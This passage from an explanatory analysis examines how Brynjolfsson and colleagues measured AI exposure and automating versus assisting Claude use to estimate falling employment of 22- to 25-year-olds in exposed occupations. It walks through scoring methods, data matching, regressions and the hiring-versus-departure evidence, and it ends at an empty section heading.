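An exposed task may still need a person. One of the rubric's examples of E2 is a doctor prescribing antihistamines, where the model can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription but the doctor has to make the decision. The labels do not separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help someone do faster.

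"GPTs are GPTs" calls the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". Its authors chose it because raters could apply it easily, and they set it high because they expected real time savings to be smaller than the raters estimated. Under this rule, a task that AI shortens by 40% gets the same label as one it cannot help with.

The score for an occupation is then:

β = (share of tasks labelled E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks labelled E2)

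E2 tasks get half weight because someone must first pay for and build the extra software. The authors also calculate a lower bound, α, which counts only E1 tasks, and an upper bound, ζ (zeta), which counts E1 and E2 tasks in full. β is always halfway between the two. O*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and the authors give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in most of their occupation scores.

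Here is the calculation for an invented occupation, a museum bookings officer with five tasks:

| Task | Label | Points | Weight | Points × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write confirmation emails to school groups | E1 | 1 | 2 (core) | 2 |
| Answer questions about free dates, using the booking system | E2 | 0.5 | 2 (core) | 1 |
| Greet groups and walk them to the first gallery | E0 | 0 | 2 (core) | 0 |
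| Translate leaflets for foreign visitors | E1 | 1 | 1 (supplemental) | 1 |
| Compile a monthly attendance report from the database | E2 | 0.5 | 1 (supplemental) | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **8** | **4.5** |

The officer's β is 4.5 divided by 8, or 0.56. This is high compared with a set of 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues summarise, in which the median score is 0.34, a quarter of occupations score 0.50 or more, and a quarter score 0.13 or less.

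If the rater instead decides that visitors with questions about dates want to talk to a person, and marks the second task E0, β drops to 0.44 and the job leaves the top quarter. A real occupation usually has more tasks, so a single label affects β less.

### Who rated the tasks

Both people and a language model rated the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the obviously physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled most of the rest. The contractors knew the technology well, but the researchers acknowledge that these contractors did not come from a wide range of occupations and may have misjudged unfamiliar work.

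The human raters also worked mostly from O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks and often shared by several occupations. The raters usually did not see which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier handing over cash and an online merchant emailing a receipt, and AI can help far more with the merchant's work.

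The model was an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced system at the time. It was given the occupation's name with every task it rated, which avoids the casino problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use GPT-4's ratings. Eloundou and colleagues treat the human ratings as their main results, though they warn that neither set is definitive.

They compared the ratings task by task:

| Comparison | Measure | Same rating | Correlation |
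|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and humans | α (E1 only) | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 and humans | β | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 and humans | ζ (E1 and E2) | 82.1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 with two versions of the prompt | β | 76.0% | 0.71 |

Much of the 80.8% agreement in the first row could have arisen by chance. Humans and GPT-4 each gave the E1 label to only about one task in seven, so they would have agreed on roughly 75% of tasks by chance. Both rated direct exposure as rare, but they often disagreed about which tasks had it. For β, which has three possible ratings, chance agreement would be about 39%, so 65.6% shows moderate agreement beyond chance. That figure somewhat overstates how well GPT-4 matches human raters, because the authors adjusted the prompt to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels.

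The last row shows how much the prompt's wording matters. Giving GPT-4 a slightly different prompt changed its rating on about a quarter of the tasks and lowered the average occupation's score from 0.33 to 0.26. The Stanford study uses only the order of the occupations, so a general fall in scores would not affect it unless the order also changed.

Averaging over many tasks removes some of the disagreement, and the authors report high agreement about whole occupations. But the GPT-4 and human top-five lists for β have no occupation in common. GPT-4's list is mathematicians, blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks. The human list is survey researchers, writers, interpreters and translators, public relations specialists and animal scientists. Dividing occupations into fifths hides much of this difference, because an occupation can move far up or down the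 list and stay in the same fifth.

### Matching the scores to the payroll records

The scores use detailed eight-digit codes based on the 2018 edition of the SOC, while ADP's codes follow the 2010 edition. In the 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first collapse the eight-digit codes to six digits, then convert them to 2010 codes with a crosswalk, a Bureau of Labor Statistics table that matches old codes to new ones.

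Both steps can combine occupations with very different scores. Professional athletes are among the 34 occupations in which Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks, but the payroll data group them with coaches, scouts and umpires, which puts them in quintile 3, the middle fifth. Coroners are grouped with compliance officers and customs brokers, which puts them in quintile 5. These two cases have little effect on the 13% finding because few people in their early twenties hold these jobs, but the same thing can happen in larger occupations.

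The method of combining scores can also change a group's score. Suppose one detailed occupation has a score of 0.70 and 1,000 workers, and another has a score of 0.30 and 9,000 workers. A simple average gives the combined group 0.50, while an average weighted by employment gives 0.34. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not specify which average they use.

The 2026 paper uses a better crosswalk than the first version, and at least one large occupation may have changed quintile as a result. The paper lists production supervisors in quintile 4, but one of its chart captions still places them in quintile 3, probably left over from the older crosswalk. Production supervisors are the third-largest occupation in quintile 4, so moving them changes the headcount of both groups. Shifts like this may partly explain why the regression results changed with the improved data processing.

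### Which occupations are in each quintile

The 2026 paper lists the 50 largest occupations in each quintile, ranked by employment in the ADP analysis sample in October 2022:

| Quintile | Three largest occupations | Others in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Freight and warehouse labourers; maids and housekeepers; industrial truck operators | Dishwashers, plumbers, fitness trainers, surgical technologists |
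| 2 | Maintenance and repair workers; nursing assistants; production helpers | Waiters, electricians, physical therapists, flight attendants |
| 3 | Taxi drivers and chauffeurs; registered nurses; retail salespeople | Truck drivers, schoolteachers, police officers, clergy |
| 4 | Sales managers; general and operations managers; production supervisors | Lawyers, family doctors, graphic designers, hotel desk clerks |
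| 5 (most exposed) | Chief executives; customer service representatives; managers not listed elsewhere | Accountants, software developers, receptionists, paralegals |

In health care, for example, exposure has a lot to do with how much of the job is paperwork and little to do with status or skill. Surgical technologists are in quintile 1, nursing assistants in 2, registered nurses in 3, nurse practitioners in 4 and medical secretaries in 5. Law has a similar split, with lawyers in quintile 4 and paralegals and legal secretaries in quintile 5.

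Chief executives are among the highest-scoring occupations because their work involves a good deal of reading, writing and analysis, and a task such as writing a budget report gets the same β whoever does it. Their high score does not mean that a chatbot could do their whole job.

Chief executives are, oddly, the largest occupation in quintile 5, ahead of customer service representatives, even though a firm normally has only one. ADP probably assigned many other senior job titles to the same code. Taxi drivers outnumber registered nurses in quintile 3, which looks like a similar problem, as the taxi driver code may include other kinds of driver. These rankings show that the occupation codes are estimates, though mislabelled executives should hardly affect results for workers aged 22 to 25.

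Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample, 66% of women and 51% of men work in occupations in the two most exposed quintiles. In the most exposed quintile, the largest occupation for women is customer service, while men are more concentrated in technical work such as software development. A decline in employment in the most exposed occupations can therefore affect different jobs for young women and young men.

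Sorting occupations into fifths makes the results easy to read, but it discards information. An occupation just above a cut-off is treated the same as the highest-scoring occupation in its fifth, even though its score may be closer to those just below the cut-off. The 13% figure comes from comparing only quintiles 1 and 5, so it depends most on which occupations are in those two groups.

### What β does and does not measure

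β is a judgement from 2023 about what was technically possible. The human raters had in mind the models then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the generation before GPT-4. The rubric assumed a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and knew nothing about the past year unless someone supplied the facts. Chatbots have since overcome both limits, so a chatbot alone can now do many of the tasks that raters marked E2.

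Much of β was a forecast even when the tasks were scored. GPT-4 labelled about 14% of tasks E1 and 42% E2. E2 tasks count for half as much as E1 tasks, so about 60% of the average task score comes from E2 tasks, whose exposure depends on hypothetical software.

AI progress since 2023 has probably raised exposure more for some occupations than for others, so a new ranking could put some of them in different quintiles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a benchmark of software engineering problems on which AI systems solved 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Software developers were already in quintile 5, so faster progress in coding cannot move them higher. But an occupation in quintile 3 whose work AI can now do would still be classified in quintile 3.

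The early date also has an advantage, because the raters could not have known which young workers would be struggling in 2025. Someone scoring occupations today might mark programming as exposed partly because they had read that employment of junior programmers had fallen, which would make the study circular.

More fundamentally, β does not measure adoption, so an accountant at a firm that bans chatbots has the same score as one at a firm that has automated its bookkeeping. Eloundou and colleagues note that cost, regulation and trust all affect whether firms adopt the technology. Random variation in adoption would mainly blur the difference between quintiles, but the occupations where firms adopt AI fastest probably differ in other ways too. Brynjolfsson's team also uses a second measure, based on people's conversations with the chatbot Claude, which is closer to actual use.

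The score also tracks education and office work. Eloundou and colleagues give GPT-4's average β by the education that an occupation usually requires:

| Typical education for entry | Average β |
|---|---|
| No formal credential | 0.10 |
| High school diploma | 0.25 |
| Some college, no degree | 0.53 |
| Associate's degree | 0.36 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.51 |
| Master's degree | 0.44 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 0.43 |

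β is not simply a measure of education, since the highest average belongs to occupations that usually require some college but no degree, and quintile 5 includes telemarketers and receptionists. But the bottom of the ranking contains hardly any graduate work. No occupation in quintile 1 has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates, and only two can be done from home. Comparing quintile 5 with quintile 1 therefore means comparing mostly office jobs with mostly manual ones, so anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 would also widen the gap. This is the most serious weakness of the measure for the study's purpose, because better ratings would not fix it.

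β also takes no account of demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in a footnote that higher productivity can either reduce or increase employment, depending on how strongly customers respond. Suppose ten translators produce 100 documents a week and AI raises each one's output by a quarter. If customers still want 100 documents, the agency needs only eight translators. If lower prices lift orders to 125, it needs all ten, and if orders reach 150, it needs twelve. The translators' β is the same in each case. A high score is therefore not a prediction that employment will fall, and a fall in high-scoring occupations is something the study had to find in the payroll data.

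Finally, β treats a job as the sum of its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues mention that barbers came out with fairly high exposure because the score did not consider how important each task was to the job. A barber who can write advertisements in half the time still has to cut hair. Weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings did not significantly change the overall findings. But Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if lists of tasks do not represent how people really work.

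### Five alternative scores

One way to check whether the result depends on GPT-4's ratings is to rank the occupations differently and count again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this in the 2026 paper with five other scores:

- **Suitability for machine learning**, which Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock published in 2018. It applies a rubric to work activities, much as β does, but it concerns machine learning in general and predates ChatGPT by four years.
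- **AI Occupational Exposure**, from Felten, Raj and Seamans in 2021. It starts from the abilities that each occupation requires and links them to what AI systems can do.
- **The language-modelling version** of that index, which the same team published in 2023.
- **The image-generation version**, also from 2023.
- **AI applicability**, from Tomlinson and colleagues in 2025. It draws on people's conversations with Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot.

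From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed quintile under all five measures, and grew in the least exposed quintiles. Under β, the fall was 12%. These figures are raw changes in headcount, so the upper one matches the original 13% only by coincidence.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the decline is an artefact of one model's ratings or one prompt. The Copilot score is especially useful because it reflects what people ask a chatbot to do, although that is not the same as what their employers have automated.

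The five scores are not independent tests. Three come from the same team and share a method, and Rock helped create both β and the 2018 machine-learning score. Eloundou and colleagues found that a set of older automation and AI measures, together with pay, accounted for 60% to 73% of the variation in their own scores. Any ranking that puts desk work near the top and manual work near the bottom will produce a similar comparison, whether or not AI caused the decline.

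Image generators are of little use to a customer service representative or an accountant, yet ranking occupations by exposure to them gives much the same employment result as ranking by exposure to language models. The most likely reason is that the two rankings are similar. If so, the payroll data cannot show which technology, if either, was responsible.

The 2018 score offers somewhat stronger support. Higher-paid occupations tend to have higher β scores, but Eloundou and colleagues note that earlier work on machine learning did not find this pattern. The decline therefore does not seem to depend on a score that rates well-paid jobs as more exposed. The alternatives do not include the human ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, which would have been the most direct check on GPT-4's ratings.

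## Separating automating from assisting uses of AI with Claude data

The β score is the same whether AI would replace the person doing a task or help that person work faster. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's series of datasets on what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to do.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, set out the method. Their main sample was one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, all from one week in December 2024. To protect users' privacy, Claude sorted the conversations and the researchers worked with the totals:

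1. A small Claude model decided whether each conversation might involve a task from someone's occupation, and discarded the rest.
2. Claude matched each remaining conversation to one O*NET task. The full list of nearly 20,000 tasks was too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers arranged it as a tree with 12 broad branches and 474 smaller ones. Claude chose the best branch at each level.
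3. Claude chose one of five patterns to describe how the user had worked with it, or "None" if the pattern was unclear. Its instructions were to use "None" liberally.

### The five patterns

Handa and colleagues call two of the patterns "automative" and three "augmentative":

| Group | Pattern | How the person uses Claude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automative | Directive | Hands over the whole task | Asks Claude to format a technical document |
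| Automative | Feedback loop | Passes on results from outside the chat until the task is done | Pastes in each new error message from a failing program |
| Augmentative | Task iteration | Works through several drafts with Claude | Gets a draft marketing strategy, then asks for concrete metrics |
| Augmentative | Learning | Asks for an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
| Augmentative | Validation | Asks Claude to check the person's own work | Asks whether a database query is correct |

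By this count, 43% of conversations were automative and 57% augmentative. In their 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the augmentative group "complementary" because growth economists already use "labor-augmenting" to mean something else.

### From conversations to occupation scores

Anthropic drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. If several occupations share a task, it divides the conversations equally among them. Here is how that would work for an invented occupation, a charity fundraiser with three tasks:

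| Task | Conversations | Occupations sharing the task | Conversations counted | Automating | Assisting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write grant applications | 600 | 2 | 300 | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Research possible donors | 100 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Host donors at events | 9 | 1 | 0 (below the minimum) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **400** | **200** | **160** | **40** |

The fundraiser's automation share is 200 out of 400, or 50%, and the assisting share is 40%. The two don't have to add up to 100%, so an occupation can score low on both, as supervisors of production workers do. The shares describe only the tasks that people bring to Claude, so hosting donors has no effect on either share, even though it is part of the fundraiser's job.

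Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations separately by automation share, assisting share and overall use. For overall use, the 2026 paper adjusts each occupation's share of Claude conversations for the number of people who work in it. Occupations whose tasks all fall below the minimum number of conversations get a zero and form a separate group. People may still have used Claude for work in these occupations, since a task with 14 conversations counts the same as a task with none.

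The authors divide the remaining occupations into fifths. More than 20% of them have an automation share of zero, so the authors can't distinguish the bottom two fifths and merge them, leaving four automation levels. Accountants and receptionists are in the highest level, and nursing assistants are in the lowest. The highest fifth for assisting use includes chief executives, registered nurses and general maintenance workers.

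The main results use what the authors call the March 2025 release of the index. This is probably the update that Anthropic (2025) published on 27 March, which covers conversations after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The data files, in Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), include the split between automating and assisting use for each task.

### Employment fell where use was mostly automating

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations with the highest automation shares. When they ranked occupations by assisting share instead, young workers' employment grew about as fast in the top fifth as in any other fifth. The 2026 paper finds the same with data to June 2026. Ranking occupations by overall Claude use gives much the same results as ranking them by β.

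Occupations with a high automation share also tend to have a lot of Claude use. The average occupation in the highest automation group accounts for 0.73% of conversations, compared with 0.05% in the lowest. A fall in employment that seems to come from automating use could therefore come from heavy use of any kind.

To separate the measures, the 2026 paper puts all three into one regression for each age group. The regression estimates how employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 varies with each measure when the other two stay the same. The authors express each measure in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely occupations differ. They then repeat the exercise with later releases of the index, pooling data from September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026:

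| Age | Automation, March 2025 | Automation, later releases | Assisting, March 2025 | Assisting, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −0.098* | −0.084* | +0.016 | −0.010 |
| 26–30 | −0.036* | −0.041* | +0.010 | −0.002 |
| 31–34 | −0.017 | −0.018 | +0.014 | −0.001 |
| 35–40 | −0.014 | −0.018* | +0.004 | −0.012 |
| 41–49 | −0.008 | −0.008 | +0.024* | +0.024* |
| 50+ | −0.006 | −0.004 | +0.015 | +0.014* |

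*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Young workers' employment grew 9.8 percentage points less for each extra standard deviation of automating use. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The link weakens quickly with age and is close to zero for workers over 40.

For assisting use, the confidence interval for the youngest group runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of nearly 6, so the regression doesn't show whether assisting use raises or lowers young people's employment. The clearest gain, 2.4 points, is among workers aged 41 to 49.

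Overall use was not significantly associated with young workers' employment after controlling for the other two measures. In the March 2025 data, each standard deviation increase in overall use was associated with 3.7 points slower employment growth among workers over 50. This does not fit well with the idea that experienced workers gain from AI, but the estimate from the later releases is too imprecise to confirm this result.

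Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the age pattern "the paper's most direct evidence on mechanism". It fits their suggestion that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. But the regression includes only the three Claude measures, with no controls for education, remote work or industry, so the age pattern, like the comparison based on β, could reflect something else that hurt young office workers.

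### Whose conversations the index counts

People who use Claude may differ from people who use other chatbots. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37.2% of the conversations in Handa and colleagues' sample. In the January 2026 release, Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and most of the heavily used tasks involved coding. The index therefore probably measures programming better than work such as bookkeeping. Claude also produced only text at the time of the first study, so designers who wanted images had reason to use other tools.

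Anthropic doesn't know the users' occupations either. Handa and colleagues estimate that 23% of the conversations left after screening were not for work and that 5–10% were for coursework. Someone planning their own diet adds to the count for dietitians. Nurses and maintenance workers may rank so high for assisting use because patients ask about symptoms and people ask how to fix their boilers. If many of the nursing conversations come from patients, growth in nursing jobs is not evidence that AI is helping nurses.

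The first study also left out business customers, including firms that connect Claude directly to their own software. This is a serious gap because an employer that wanted to automate a job would probably use such a connection. The later releases include these connections, and the automation estimate for young workers barely changed when the study was repeated, moving from −0.098 to −0.084.

The labels describe how one person works with Claude, which may differ from the effect on that person's colleagues. A manager who refines a marketing plan with Claude counts as assisted, even if a junior analyst used to do that work. The automating label also covers some conversations in which the user stays involved, such as when a programmer spends an hour pasting in error messages. Handa and colleagues note that users may edit Claude's answers after leaving the chat, so the true share of assisting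 use may be higher than 57%.

### How reliable the sorting is

Handa and colleagues checked Claude's sorting by hand, using 150 conversations for each step. They judged the O*NET task acceptable in 86% of cases and the pattern the best choice in 90.7%. If the two kinds of error are independent, Claude got both right in about 78% of conversations. The reviewers judged Claude's answers instead of labeling the conversations independently, which probably made agreement more likely. They also had to use conversations on which users had sent feedback, which may not be typical.

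In a second, tougher check, the team grouped similar conversations and matched each group to a task, instead of matching conversations one by one. They then compared how much use each method assigned to different kinds of work. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the lowest agreement was 0.95 for broad occupational categories, 0.58 for individual occupations and 0.22 for tasks. The Stanford study ranks individual occupations, so the relevant figure is 0.58, which is only moderate agreement.

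As with the occupation codes, random errors alone are unlikely to have produced the automation result, but they are a bigger problem for the comparison between automating and assisting use. When two related measures go into the same regression, the estimate for the one with fewer errors tends to include part of the other's effect. Assisting use could therefore appear not to harm young workers partly because the index measures it less accurately.

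### Occupations with little Claude use

For many occupations, the shares come from very few tasks. An average of 4.8 tasks per occupation had enough conversations to be included, while O*NET lists about 19. Handa and colleagues found Claude use in a quarter of physical therapists' tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment.

Low use particularly affects the assisting ranking. Occupations in its bottom two fifths average just 0.01% and 0.09% of conversations, and Claude often found no clear pattern in them. Those in the top three fifths average between 0.33% and 0.47%. The lower end of the ranking therefore mostly contains occupations with little AI use of any kind, rather than ones where AI replaces people.

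Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the headcounts after excluding the occupations coded zero and, among the rest, the fifth with the least use. The results were similar, so the contrast does not depend on those occupations. With the later releases, they describe the relationship between assisting use and employment as "mixed". The evidence that employment falls with automating use is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does not fall with assisting use.

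### Claude use came after the first employment changes

The regression measures employment from November 2022, but the first Claude data come from more than two years later. By then employers had already changed their hiring, which may have affected how people used AI. For example, if an accounting firm stopped recruiting graduates because business was slow, its senior accountants might take over the routine work and hand some of it to Claude. The loss of junior jobs would then have caused the rise in automating use, rather than resulted from it.

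This objection applies less to the β ratings, which date from 2023, than to the later index releases, the last of which appeared only two months before the employment data end. The published regression covers the whole period from 2022. A better test would use the March 2025 scores to predict only what happened afterwards.

### States that use Claude more

The 2026 paper also uses the index to compare states. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted each state's Claude use for the size of its labour force and sorted the states into four tiers, from "leading" to "emerging". They then counted young workers in each tier by quintile of β exposure.

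In the leading states, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% from November 2022, compared with 12% nationally. The fall was smallest in the emerging states. The 19% matches the 2026 headline figure only by coincidence, since it is an absolute fall and the headline figure is a relative shortfall.

Unlike occupation scores, the comparison shows whether the same kinds of jobs fared differently in places with different levels of AI use. Entry-level employment fell more where people use AI more, as we would expect if AI is reducing it. But states with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology companies, which cut back after the pandemic for other reasons. The fall was also unusually large in the West, so the gaps between tiers may partly reflect regional differences.

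Young people leaving a state can also cause an absolute fall, so the gap between exposed and less exposed workers within each tier would be a better measure than the 19%. Even this gap would not show whether the employers that cut entry-level jobs were the ones using AI, so other researchers have turned to data on individual firms.

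## How employment changed by age and exposure

The study's simplest evidence is a monthly count of workers in each age band and exposure quintile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide each count by the same group's count in a base month, so every group equals 1 in that month, and a group at 0.89 has 11% fewer workers than it had then. The base month is October 2022 in the August 2025 paper and November 2022 in the 2026 paper.

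### Young workers fell behind in exposed jobs

In their August 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first examined individual occupations. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had grown. The pattern was similar for customer service representatives and for marketing and sales managers, though the decline among young managers was smaller.

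The pattern disappeared in less exposed work. Employment of stock clerks changed by about the same amount at every age, and among health aides the youngest group grew fastest. The health aides are useful evidence because they make it harder to argue that employers had simply lost interest in young people. But these are a handful of examples from several hundred occupations, so the pooled figures matter more:

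| Group | Late 2022 to July 2025 | November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | −6% | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed quintiles | Between +6% and +13% | +10% |
| Older workers, two most exposed quintiles | +6% to +9% | About +10% (ages 35–49) |

The columns come from different versions of the data, with different firms and different treatment of missing job titles, so changes from one column to the next are approximate.

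In the 2026 data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9% because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of these workers in November 2022. Employment in those quintiles fell by 11%, which took about 6 percentage points off the total, while 10% growth in the other three quintiles added back about 4. Employment grew in every older age band over the same period, with the largest increase, 11%, among workers aged 35 to 40.

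The decline was also fairly broad across occupations. Young workers' employment rose in about 60% of the occupations in quintile 1 but in only about 30% of those in quintile 5. These percentages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size, so they don't measure how many workers the decline affected.

By the July 2026 update of the dashboard, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reported declines among customer service representatives aged 26 to 30 and modest declines among software developers just above the youngest age band. Some of these declines may have occurred because fewer young workers were hired earlier, and that smaller group has since aged into the next band.

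### How the 19% shortfall works

The kept-pace shortfall combines two of the figures in the table. Imagine 100 young workers in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022. By June 2026 there are 89. If their number had grown by 10%, as it did in the three less exposed quintiles, there would be 110. The calculation is:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment is therefore 19% lower than it would have been. The gap of 21 workers is 19%, not 21%, because it is divided by 110 instead of 100.

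Of those 21 workers, 11 reflect an actual fall in headcount and 10 reflect growth that did not happen. It is therefore fair to say that employment is 19% below where it would otherwise be, but not that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

The calculation assumes that young people's employment would otherwise have grown as fast in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones. Nobody can verify this, but older workers provide a rough check. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles also grew by about 10%, so comparing young workers with them would again give a shortfall of about 19%.

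This measure depends on the choice of a base month, an exposure score and a dividing line between more and less exposed occupations, although the authors say it needs no modelling choices. Readers can see these choices more easily than those in a regression, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler figure as a headline.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The 13% and 16% figures come from a regression that compares exposure quintile 5 with quintile 1 within firms. The 19% figure is based on raw headcounts and compares the top two quintiles with the bottom three.

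The grouping of the quintiles seems to affect the gap in employment growth less than the regression does. In the raw data, the gap between quintiles 5 and 1 was about 20.5 percentage points by mid-2026, almost the same as the 21-point gap between the pooled groups. The regression's estimated gap within firms was much smaller by then.

The like-for-like change is the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues give for the kept-pace shortfall, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

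A shortfall can widen because exposed jobs shrink or because other jobs grow. The dashboard's figures for men and women suggest that recently it was mostly the former. They show how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the year before the July 2026 update:

| | Most exposed quintile | Least exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −5.4% | −3.6% |
| Men | −3.1% | +1.1% |

Employment fell among young women in the least exposed jobs, which is a reason not to attribute all the recent weakness to AI. These jobs include cleaning, warehouse work and food preparation, where a chatbot can do little of the work.

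### Measuring the gap occupation by occupation

The pooled headcounts give no margin of error. For that, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a long-difference regression, which compares employment on two distant dates and ignores the months between. Each observation is one occupation, and the outcome is its percentage change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026. The authors run the regression separately for each age band:

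growth = a + b₂Q₂ + b₃Q₃ + b₄Q₄ + b₅Q₅ + error

Each Q equals 1 if the occupation belongs to that exposure quintile and 0 otherwise. Quintile 1 has no term, so *a* is its average growth. The coefficient b₅ is average growth in quintile 5 minus average growth in quintile 1.

The regression weights occupations by employment, so large occupations count for more. Suppose one occupation shrinks by 10%, from 900 workers to 810, while another grows by 20%, from 100 to 120. The simple average is growth of 5%, although total employment fell from 1,000 to 930. Weighting by starting employment correctly gives a fall of 7%. With weights like these and no other variables, the regression reproduces the raw headcount gap and adds a measure of its uncertainty.

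For workers aged 22 to 25, b₅ is −0.179 (standard error 0.036), so employment in the most exposed occupations grew about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 25 points, so random differences between occupations are very unlikely to explain the gap. Allowing employment in related occupations to move together gives similar or slightly smaller standard errors.

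This estimate comes from the smaller panel that starts in January 2018, which the authors prefer for this regression. The panel that starts in 2021 gives a slightly larger gap. The table shows quintile 5's growth relative to quintile 1 in each panel, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Age | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
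| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −7.4 (2.8) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −3.0 (2.8) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | −3.2 (2.6) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (3.2) | +1.7 (2.4) |
| 50+ | −0.9 (2.9) | −1.7 (2.3) |

The authors' statement that experienced workers show "no comparable gap" is well supported for people over 30. It is less clearly supported for people aged 26–30, whose gap is less than half that of the youngest group but is statistically significant in the 2021 panel.

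Among the youngest workers, the main drop in employment growth comes between exposure quintiles 3 and 4. In the 2018 panel, employment in quintiles 2 and 3 grew about as fast as in quintile 1, but it grew 14.5 points less in quintile 4 and 17.9 points less in quintile 5. This supports the decision to compare the top two quintiles with the bottom three.

It also doesn't fit well with the idea that more exposure means proportionately fewer jobs. The scores may be too rough to rank occupations within the exposed group, or occupations in the top two quintiles may share some other trait, such as being mostly office work. These estimates have no controls, and controlling for differences in education between occupations roughly halves the gap for the youngest workers.

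### What older workers can and cannot rule out

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use older workers as a placebo group, which should show a similar gap if something other than the suspected cause is responsible. For example, a collapse in demand for accounting services should have reduced employment among 45-year-old accountants as well as 23-year-old ones. Instead, employment of 41- to 49-year-olds grew slightly faster in quintile 5 than in quintile 1, though the difference could be due to chance.

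This age pattern is good evidence against a shock that hit exposed occupations equally at every age, but weaker evidence against a general slowdown in hiring. A firm that stops recruiting but keeps its existing staff will lose young workers first, because people in their early twenties are much more likely to need a new job. Older workers may keep their jobs simply because the firm hired them years ago.

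Older workers are also an imperfect comparison group if, as the authors suggest, AI makes experience more valuable. AI may then have raised older workers' employment in exposed jobs, and part of the difference between age groups would come from those gains rather than from young people's losses.

### Fewer hires rather than more departures

A group's headcount can fall because more people leave or because fewer people arrive. In this invented example, a group starts the year with 100 workers, and nobody moves into or out of it through a birthday or a change of occupation:

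| | Leave | Hired | Workers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable employment | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| More departures | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Less hiring | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Both fall, hiring by more | 30 | 20 | 90 |

The last three rows end with the same headcount, but people's experiences differ greatly between them. More departures mean that people are losing or leaving their jobs, while less hiring mainly affects people trying to get hired.

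To tell these cases apart, the authors follow individual workers from month to month. They count a hire when a worker appears at a firm but wasn't there the month before, and a separation when a worker who was there the month before is gone. The hiring and separation rates are the 12-month totals of each, divided by the group's headcount at the start of that period. In the first row above, for example, the hiring rate is 40 divided by 100, or 40%.

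By this definition, a move from one employer in the sample to another counts as both a separation and a hire, while a promotion within a firm counts as neither. The authors separately track people who age out of a band or switch exposure quintiles.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen across age groups and exposure levels. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in quintile 5 as in quintile 1. If firms had been dismissing exposed young workers in unusual numbers, their separation rate should have risen or at least fallen less. A gap in hiring rates opened after 2022, with exposed young workers doing worse. This pattern is closest to the last row of the example.

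This is persuasive evidence about total departures, but weaker evidence about layoffs. Separations include both dismissals and resignations, so a fall in resignations could hide a rise in dismissals. Young workers who see few openings elsewhere have good reason to stay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with degrees, so it would be too strong to say that AI has caused no layoffs.

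The authors warn that hiring and departures also affect each other. In the last row, ten fewer people leave, so the firm needs ten fewer replacements even if its plans have not changed. Only the other ten missing hires shrink the workforce. The figures alone cannot show whether firms cut recruitment because of AI, because fewer staff were leaving or because business was weak.

The rates are measured from one January to the next, so they do not cover the last few months of the employment data. They also come from the panel of firms present since 2018. These firms were well established when ChatGPT appeared, and hiring at new companies may have changed differently.

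### No matching fall in total employment

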